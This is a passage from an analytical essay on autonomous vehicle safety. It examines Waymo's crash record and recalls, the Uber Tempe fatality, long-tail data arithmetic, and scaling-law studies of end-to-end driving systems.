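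That left 736 crashes, many of them tiny scrapes that a human driver would never have reported. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars driving with no human at the wheel.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front twice, while other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times.

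Teoh and colleagues' overall result agrees with Waymo's 82 percent, but the two use very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. They averaged over the whole urban area and added nothing for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes, which is why the two percentages are still similar. A harsher test would compare Waymo's own, broader count of its injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) with their lower human rate across all the cities (1.49). Waymo's rate would still be 55 percent lower, though this is only a rough check because the years and the mix of cities don't match.

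Waymo's data has other, more important limits. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none is weak evidence about its risk of fatal crashes. Its cars were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but with so few cases the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7. Waymo's later, larger data set is more reassuring, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65.

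IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles gives a valid comparison only if the roads and operating conditions also match.

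None of this applies to other companies. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, so, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes, such studies are limited to operators that publish it. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, but had no mileage from which to calculate a rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Judging learned driving by Waymo alone therefore risks some survivorship bias.

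### The school buses of Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a recall. For Waymo, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software change.

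A long-standing feature stopped Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no trouble at school buses until Waymo released software, dated 20 August, that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

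Waymo later identified the first case as an event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the behaviour and wrote a fix, which reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo knew of 12 police citations, but there had been no collisions.

The violations continued. The Austin school district had counted 19 by early December, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that five were in November and one was on 1 December. Some of the cars in November may not yet have had the fix, but the December car must have had it. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school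 bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said it believed its updated cars now performed better around school buses than human drivers.

On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall for the fix it had already installed. Another car passed a bus on 12 January 2026, which brought the district's count to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district also let Waymo collect data on its buses to help, but that didn't work either, according to a March 2026 WIRED report cited in Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*.

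In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the total is not public, so outsiders cannot work out whether violations became rarer per mile as the fleet grew. Waymo told reporters that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

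The case fits the black-box argument only in part. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who gave the example of the orange shirts, counts any mistake as an edge case unless faulty equipment caused it, reasoning that the mistake proves the car was under-trained for the situation. On that definition, no failure could count against the argument. In the cases that led to the recall, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on, whereas earlier software had not driven on in this way. A change to one part of the system had altered the car's behaviour in a situation the engineers apparently hadn't checked.

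That still supports the claim that developers can't foresee such failures, and so does the unsuccessful repair. If the original explanation was complete, removing the faulty priority should have ended all violations except those with a different cause. Koopman speculates that end-to-end training makes it hard to work out which data will change an unwanted behavior, but no filing confirms this.

### Floodwater, closed lanes and a hidden officer

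On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

The car detected the water but didn't stop, so better sensors may not have helped. The networks in Fail2Drive had the same difficulty with walls and blocked roads, although it isn't clear from the filing whether a learned planner or a written rule made Waymo's car keep going. As a first remedy, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It left the driving software unchanged while it worked on a permanent fix.

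Freeway roadworks were harder to avoid. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it decided on a recall.

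Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

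California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. The company filed another recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, before it had a fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

A second recall filed the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would assume that an instruction to wait still applied. A driving system has to remember the instruction when its sensors can no longer detect the officer, and work out when it stops applying. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

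These situations are all fairly ordinary. Koopman argues that many edge cases are unusual combinations of familiar things, and gives the example of a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A training set could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs but very few examples of a worker holding a stop sign.

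### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

A low crash rate and a repeated failure are compatible because the rate is an average over everything the cars do. If $f_s$ is the number of times per mile that the fleet meets a situation $s$, and $p_s$ is the chance that it then has an injury crash, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_s f_s\,p_s.$$

Suppose a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles, illegally passes 5 percent of them, and injures someone in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would meet about 13,600 buses and commit 680 violations. These would cause 0.7 injury crashes on average, which would hardly change the fleet's total of about 180. A parent in Austin could reasonably find 680 violations unacceptable even though the cars were far safer than human drivers overall.

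Crash counts leave out near misses, such as the 13 entries into construction zones in April and May and the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, none of which caused a collision. These incidents may still carry a serious risk. If one such entry in 500 killed a road worker, the most likely result of 24 entries would still be no collisions.

Human drivers crash mainly in ordinary situations, when they are distracted, tired, drunk or in a hurry. A computer is never any of these, which probably explains much of Waymo's advantage at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. Because most miles are driven in familiar conditions, Waymo would keep that advantage even if its cars handled a flooded road worse than almost any human. Its crash record is therefore compatible with the black-box argument that such systems cope poorly with new situations.

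Shared software adds a risk that the average doesn't show. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually doesn't, but every Waymo car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake. Five cars entered closed lanes on one day in April, and seven did so on one day in May. Waymo treats crashes as independent when it calculates its confidence intervals. This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but it would understate the uncertainty about a storm or power cut that affected hundreds of cars at once.

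Shared software also has an advantage, because a repair can reach every car within days, faster than any campaign could retrain every human driver in Phoenix. How much this helps depends on whether repairs last. In both the school bus and freeway cases, incidents continued after Waymo had told the regulator that the remedy was in place.

### What supports the record besides the network

Waymo's crash rate measures its whole taxi service, of which the network is only one part. The company chooses where and when its cars drive, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped beforehand. The driving system also combines learned parts with structured outputs and a separate check.

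Waymo can also keep its cars out of situations they handle badly. After the flood it excluded certain roads and weather, and in November it excluded freeways. Both decisions probably made the public safer without making the network better at handling floods or closed lanes. Such exclusions work only for hazards the company already recognises and can locate on a map or in a forecast.

Waymo relies on remote assistance for situations its cars can't handle alone. Koopman calls today's robotaxis a hybrid of computer and human driver, and doubts that they could operate widely without this help. He sets four conditions for remote assistance to work.

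First, the car has to detect when it needs help, which is difficult because a network may be just as confident about a scene it has misread. Cars that drove between cones at speed had probably not detected a problem, or had given something else higher priority. The San Antonio car, by contrast, had detected the water and so had grounds to stop and request help, but the filing doesn't record whether it did.

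The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software sold to private owners requires a human to supervise it. In October 2024, federal regulators began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the software was in use, one of which killed a pedestrian. They wanted to know whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Without a warning, a driver may not realise that the cameras are detecting less than a person can see.

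Koopman's second condition is that the remote assistant understands the situation, which may depend on something that happened before the call. An assistant who sees only the live video might not know that the car passed a "road closed" sign a few hundred metres back. The third condition is that the assistant has enough time and control to act. Koopman estimates that it can take tens of seconds to grasp a complicated scene. At 105 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so an assistant is of little use on a freeway unless the car slows down first. Waymo's June remedy included slowing in suspected construction zones and making more remote assistance available there, which would help meet the third condition if the car suspects a construction zone early enough.

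The fourth condition concerns mistakes by the assistants. If a car can't detect whether a traffic light is red and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the car has no independent way to catch the error. Companies therefore need to train and monitor their assistants as people whose work affects safety. They also need enough assistants to cope when a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city and hundreds of cars send requests for help at once.

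Koopman's claim that every incident in the news comes from a failure of one of these conditions is too broad. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. No remote helper could have stepped in during the second or two available. Investigators can more usefully ask whether the car should already have been driving more slowly, given that a crossing guard and other children were nearby.

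### What the recall filings leave out

Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect empty on its federal recall forms for school buses, floods and construction zones, though descriptions elsewhere on the forms give partial answers. For school buses, the company blamed changed predictions that triggered a feature for giving way. For the flooded road, it stated that the car had detected the water, which suggests the fault was in planning. For the construction zones, it wrote that the cars had given too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Those are faults in planning and perception respectively, and a reader can't tell which was involved in each of the 13 entries.

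The filings also don't show whether a remote assistant was involved in these events. Federal crash reports are no clearer. Teoh and colleagues found 372 crashes for which the company listed the operator type as "none". All of them were Waymo's, although Waymo is known to use remote assistance. For other companies, the reports don't distinguish between a person who steers the car remotely and one who only advises it.

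The filings also lack the figures needed to judge how serious a failure is. To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers at school buses, an outsider would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the filing gives no rate for human drivers or for Waymo's cars.

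A full investigation can reveal much more. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done from its logs.

The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was some 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour. With a half-second delay and firm braking, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road and often treated her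 as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule meant to prevent false alarms then delayed braking by one second. The person supervising the car had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause.

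The unstable labels look like the trouble one would expect from a learned detector facing an unusual combination, a person on foot with a bicycle. They were so dangerous because of two rules that engineers had written and could have read at any time. One erased the record of the pedestrian's path, and the other delayed braking. Perception, planning and human supervision all contributed to the failure of Uber's car, and investigators needed second-by-second records to separate them. Nobody has published such records for Waymo's recalls, but the NTSB is investigating the Santa Monica crash, so there may eventually be a comparable account of it.

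## Does more driving data close the gap?

Waymo's engineers fixed how the software handles school buses and closed lanes only after the cars had made mistakes on the road. As a fleet records more driving, it should meet fewer situations that are new to it, which is why Nebot and Berrio Perez expect models trained on whole fleets' driving to cope better with novel scenes. The size of the improvement depends on how quickly new situations become rare and on whether training on one kind of situation helps with another.

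### How much is missing from the recordings?

Engineers can estimate what their recordings leave out from the recordings themselves. Suppose they log a million unusual events and sort them into kinds, such as "mattress in lane" or "horse on road", and 20,000 of the events are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next event belongs to a kind missing from the log:

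$$\frac{n_1}{n} = \frac{20{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2\%,$$

where $n$ is the number of events and $n_1$ the number that are the only one of their kind. To see why this works, remove one event from the log at random. There is a 2 percent chance that the rest of the log contains nothing of the same kind, and the next event on the road is in much the same position as the one removed.

How fast this share falls depends on how common the rare kinds are. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, then with a $\beta$ of 2, the 1,000th kind is a million times rarer than the most common one. With a $\beta$ of 1.25, it is only about 5,600 times rarer, so rare kinds make up much more of the total.

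After $n$ events, the log probably contains every kind with a frequency above about $1/n$, which means roughly the first $n^{1/\beta}$ kinds. The kinds beyond rank $i$ have a combined share that shrinks as $i^{-(\beta-1)}$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$\text{unseen share} \propto n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 2, the exponent is one half, and cutting the unseen share to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. If $\beta$ is 1.25, the exponent is one fifth, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much, so the engineers would have to log 100 billion events instead of a million to get from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

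In a set of slides, Koopman (2018) shows that how much testing improves safety depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. He imagines a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles, fixing whatever goes wrong. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the company sees each about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, it sees only 1 percent of them. Even after the company fixes those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, so the testing has made it almost no safer.

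The company could tell which case it was in by applying the Good–Turing estimate to its log. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any of the thousand or so in the log would be the only one of its kind, but if there were 100,000, about 99 percent would be. Waymo's repeated failures with school buses and closed lanes look more like the case with few kinds, though regulators are more likely to notice a repeated failure than a one-off.

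*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough, so the car must also handle new situations and detect when something unexpected has happened. More recently, Koopman has compared severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which matter most but probably won't appear in a sample of a million tickets. Koopman adds that companies don't need to catch every rare case, only enough that people will accept the remaining risk.

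This arithmetic doesn't give a failure rate, because a car may handle an unseen kind of event well if it resembles something in the recordings. The result also depends on how people sort events into kinds. The log will soon look complete if every object in the lane counts as one kind, but it never will if a brown sofa and a grey one count as two. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that the industry blamed a "long-tail challenge" that nobody had rigorously defined. The sorting that matters is the one the network has learned, which engineers can't look up.

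### Mobileye's argument that rare cases are even harder to learn

A network may need to see a rare case many times to learn it. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that this need for repetition halves the exponent. They lead Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers.

In the model, nine in ten training examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side. The recording shows whichever answer the driver chose. The remaining tenth consists of many rare cases, each with one fixed answer, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. A small network trains on one example at a time. A given rare case makes up a fraction $p$ of the examples.

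1. Each time the case appears, training pushes the relevant weight in the right direction. After $T$ examples, these pushes add up to about $pT$.
2. Each common example pushes the weights towards the answer that the driver happened to choose. These pushes average zero but don't cancel exactly. Like a walker who takes each step at random, the weight ends up about $\sqrt{T}$ steps from where it began. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push affects the direction that matters for the rare case, so the noise is about $\sqrt{T/d}$.
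3. The network learns the case only if the signal is at least as large as the noise:

$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td} \gtrsim 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

If a case makes up one in a million examples and the inputs have 1,000 dimensions, a million examples would include the case about once. To learn it, the network would need about 1,000 appearances of the case, which would take a billion examples.

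A log of $n$ events contains kinds of event with frequencies down to about $1/n$, but a network trained on $T$ examples learns only those with frequencies down to about $1/\sqrt{dT}$. The square root halves the exponent, so by the same argument as before, the share of cases not yet learned falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$.

| $\beta$ | Exponent for seeing a kind once | Data for a tenfold cut | Exponent for learning it amid noise | Data for a tenfold cut |
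|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100 times | 0.25 | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1,000 times | 0.17 | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 100,000 times | 0.10 | 10 billion times |

The weak point is Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's assumption that each rare case can have its own arbitrary answer, which they suggest choosing at random. Under that assumption, learning to stop for a hay bale doesn't help a network respond to a sofa. This rules out what supporters of scale are counting on, that a network can apply what it learned from one case to another. On real roads, the right response to most strange objects is the same, which is to avoid hitting them.

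In the Fail2Drive experiment, driving models usually braked for unfamiliar things that crossed their path, so they must have carried over some of what they had learned. They did far worse when they had to perform an unfamiliar manoeuvre. The theorem may therefore apply better to unfamiliar manoeuvres than to unfamiliar objects.

The derivation also has a gap, because it adds up noise from common examples over the whole of training. In the finished network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, the unit that handles a rare case switches off for common examples, and a unit of this type receives no correction from an example that leaves it off. The noise should therefore fade as the units specialise. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture but do not prove that deeper networks would do even worse than their small one.

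### Do language models scale as slowly as Mobileye suggests?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models as evidence that the problem is real. They say that under this law, error falls as $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the amount of data and $\alpha$ is below 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, cutting error to a hundredth takes $10^{20}$ times as much data.

The Chinchilla paper has a different exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

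$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text. With an exponent of 0.28, cutting the last term to a hundredth takes about 14 million times as much text. That is a great deal, but it is roughly 7 trillion times less than $10^{20}$. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, found this fit inconsistent with the results of Hoffmann's other two methods, so the exact exponents are uncertain.

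The earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found exponents of about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Its fitted curves fall towards zero, whereas those of Hoffmann and colleagues level off at 1.69, to account for the uncertainty that remains however good the model is, because nobody can always predict the next word. A curve without a floor needs a smaller exponent to fit the same flattening data. Neither study's exponents measure how fast a car's rate of dangerous mistakes would fall.

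Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a $\beta$ of 2 as typical of natural language. Their formula then gives an exponent of 0.25, which is close to Hoffmann's 0.28 and well above the figure they set out to explain. They get 0.1 by setting $\beta$ to 1.25, but they don't measure $\beta$ for driving.

Slow learning has other possible explanations. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponents of language models from how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much easier the next word becomes to predict with more context. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and matched training results on two collections of text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that the loss follows a power law whenever a model has to learn many separate tasks whose weights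 follow a power law. This supports the basic arithmetic of rare events without the extra penalty for noise.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells an alternative to plain end-to-end scaling and published the theorem alongside a description of its own tool for finding rare failures. The argument still plausibly explains why a network could be trained on a rare case and fail to learn it. But there is little evidence that it predicts how much data self-driving systems need.

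### What happens when developers add data?

Two large studies have measured how scale affects driving itself. The NVIDIA study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the black-box argument because its networks received raw camera images. The researchers trained networks on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, doubling the amount each time. Each network predicted the car's path over the next three seconds, and the researchers measured the distance between the end of that path and where the human driver went.

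They set the error at 16 hours to 1 and found that it followed

$$\text{error} = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396},$$

where $x$ is the number of hours. The exponent is about four times the one Mobileye warns about. Even so, going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error only from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. Naumann and colleagues calculated that another 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000 and 5 percent about 273,000.

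The floor explains why returns are so poor despite an encouraging exponent. At 8,192 hours the curve gives an error of 0.581, and unlimited data of the same kind would reduce that by less than 7 percent, because the rest is floor. However, the floor depends partly on the network. A larger network matched the small one's best result with only about 3,000 hours of data. These curves also tend to underestimate how much data is needed. One fitted to the smaller amounts of data predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that took 8,192.

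More data did little for the driving itself. In a realistic simulator, on two highway routes with hardly any traffic, the distance the car covered before leaving the road rose until the network had 256 hours of data, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Making the training images look more like the simulator's didn't help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. Naumann and colleagues partly blame compounding error, which more recordings of good driving don't fix. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites this study as evidence of steady gains in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but the closed-loop gains levelled off after 256 hours.

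Waymo got better closed-loop results with far more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, more than 50 times as much as NVIDIA's largest set. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict how the car and other road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

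Loss fell steadily as the computing budget grew. A budget $C$ is best used when the number of parameters grows as $C^{0.63}$ and the number of examples as $C^{0.44}$, so ten times the computing calls for about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. These exponents don't measure how fast driving improves. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, and needed more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common behaviour.

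The models then drove in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing increased, again towards a floor. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* presents this as the first sign that more data and computing can improve real-world driving. According to the technical report, however, the range of computing tested was too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop driving. Model size and data also grew together, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone.

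The difference in inputs may explain much of the contrast with NVIDIA. Waymo's models received a list of road users with their positions, sizes and speeds, along with lane lines and the states of traffic lights. Other software had already done the perception. Such a list is much the same in a simulator as on the road, whereas NVIDIA's networks had to process artificial images. But if a hay bale is missing from the list, even a larger planner can't detect it, so the Waymo study can't show whether more data helps a network recognise a strange object.

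The black-box argument is about situations missing from the training data, and neither study measured whether more data helps with those. Naumann and colleagues tested their networks in places that were absent from the training data, which is a strength, but deliberately kept the mix of conditions the same. In both training and testing, about 36 percent of the driving was on motorways, 84 percent was in daylight and 5 percent was on snow or ice. Baniodeh and colleagues picked varied and interesting scenes for their closed-loop test, but didn't check whether the training data contained similar ones. A direct test would remove every recording of, say, level crossings, train networks on growing amounts of the remaining data, and plot how they behave at level crossings. If failures there kept falling, more data would be making up for the missing experience.

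### Driving in new cities

The best case for more driving data comes from companies that take one trained system to new places. Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving systems for carmakers, took a single model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining it or using detailed maps. According to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), the company had no data from 14 percent of those cities and only sparse recordings from partners for another 47 percent. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. By early 2026 the count had passed 500 cities, according to OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that has invested in Wayve.

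Wayve has also reported that 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought a system developed in Britain close to its British performance (James, 2025, *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*). The system had to learn to drive on the other side of the road, turn right on red and merge onto freeways. When Wayve then took the system to Germany, its early results were three times as good as its first results in America. Training on data from all three countries worked better in each than training on local data alone. In Japan, the system drove on its first day and doubled its score on an internal measure after a month of collecting data (UKTN, 2025, *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan*).

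These results suggest that a system doesn't have to learn each case separately. The German results started out better, so experience in Britain and America must have been of some use there. Adapting to a new vehicle also seems to take little data. Wayve reported an eightfold improvement on a new type of car after 100 hours of driving it, and Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, reports that its system drove a new Volvo model without any new real-world data. By contrast, a lidar detector lost accuracy when researchers moved it from a robotaxi to a bus.

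However, a human supervised all of Wayve's driving in the 90 cities, and the company left a serious gap in the evidence by not publishing how often that person had to take over. A threefold or eightfold improvement on an unpublished measure could mean going from poor to mediocre or from good to excellent.

The tour was also too short to provide much evidence about rare events. Ten thousand hours across 90 cities is about 110 hours per city. A situation that arises once in 10,000 hours would have come up about once on the tour, and one that arises once in a million hours would almost certainly not have come up. A new city mostly contains familiar things in a new arrangement, and a camera network trained without Pittsburgh scenes drove there as well as one trained on them. Wayve's results show that learned driving can transfer to new streets with little local data, but they don't show how the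 system responds to something like a flood.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, expects to enter new markets quickly because the company doesn't have to map roads or write code for local quirks (Shirouzu, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, 2026). In the same article, Koopman predicts that deploying driverless cars safely across the United States will take at least a decade and probably require innovations.

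### Collecting the right data instead of more

A developer who knows which scenes are missing can look for them. Suppose a situation arises once in 100,000 hours of driving. A random sample of 8,192 hours, the size of NVIDIA's largest set, would probably not contain it. But 100,000 customers' cars, each driven for an hour a day, would encounter it about 365 times a year, and the company would need to save only those clips. This is the main advantage of a large fleet, but the company has to be able to pick out the right few seconds from 36.5 million hours of driving.

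Under Mobileye's noise argument, the number of examples needed to learn a case grows as $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the case's share of the training data. Making a case 100 times more common therefore cuts the amount of training it needs by a factor of 10,000. Experiments also suggest that adding rare cases helps, though they don't confirm that figure. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained end-to-end models on 4 million recordings of 23 types of situation. Adding rare situations helped more than adding recordings at random, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026).

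Mobileye has built an agent called Meteor to find these cases automatically. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, start from the fact that ordinary training lowers the average error, which hardly changes if a car always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist. They propose lowering the error in the worst kind of situation instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_{s}\, \bar{\ell}_s(\theta),$$

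where $\bar{\ell}_s(\theta)$ is the average error that a system with weights $\theta$ makes over many variations of situation $s$. Each situation is one that someone could describe in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in whichever situation has the highest average. Taking an average within each situation matters, because otherwise a single wrongly labelled picture could become the worst case and training would chase it.

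Meteor looks for these situations with a model that handles both images and text. It examines a failure and proposes a cause, for example that the driving system recognises people only when their head, torso and legs are all visible. It then searches an index of millions of hours of driving with phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the driving system does much worse than average on the scenes Meteor finds, Meteor accepts the explanation and uses those scenes for training. If there is too little footage, it generates video.

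This is a sensible way to deal with failures that engineers can describe. But Mobileye has published only examples of what Meteor finds, not measurements of how much safer it makes a car. Meteor also starts from the system's mistakes on existing recordings, so it can't find a kind of event that has never been recorded. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the long tail as huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. Koopman thinks there are too many rare cases to catch, largely because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Nobody has settled this, and a good first step would be to check whether Meteor finds fewer new types of failure as the fleet drives more.

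Finding the right scenes doesn't guarantee a repair either, as Waymo found when it recorded Austin's school buses and the violations continued.

### Synthetic scenes and self-play

Developers can also generate video of scenes their cars haven't met, and the networks that do this improve predictably with scale. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) used more than 200 training runs to predict the loss of a model eight times larger than any used for the fit, and the prediction was within 3.6 percent of the result. Repeating footage worked about as well as adding new footage, so the 5,500 hours available were not yet limiting the models' improvement.

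Repeating footage in training makes better use of it but can't add kinds of events that it lacks. A generator can put a known object into snow or darkness, which should help keep the system from relying on shortcuts such as the link between warning signs and lane changes. It is less reliable for things that rarely appear in its own training data. A generated flood may look right even though the water moves wrongly or gives no clue to its depth. Someone also has to decide what the car should do in the generated scene, because no human driver was there to imitate.

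Self-play removes the need for human examples. Many copies of a driving system share a simulated town and learn by reinforcement, with rewards for making progress without crashing. Early in training the copies crash constantly, so they get far more practice with near misses than they would from recordings of careful drivers. They also learn from the positions their own mistakes put them in, which addresses compounding error. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to end-to-end systems.

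The copies can find dangerous interactions that no programmer thought of, such as two cars repeatedly giving way to each other and then both moving off. However, because they learn to drive among copies of themselves, they may develop habits that human drivers don't share. They also experience only the objects and physics in the simulator. If its roads are always dry, a car could practise for a billion simulated miles without learning to stop at a flooded road.

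## Do separate modules or verbal reasoning generalise better than end-to-end training?

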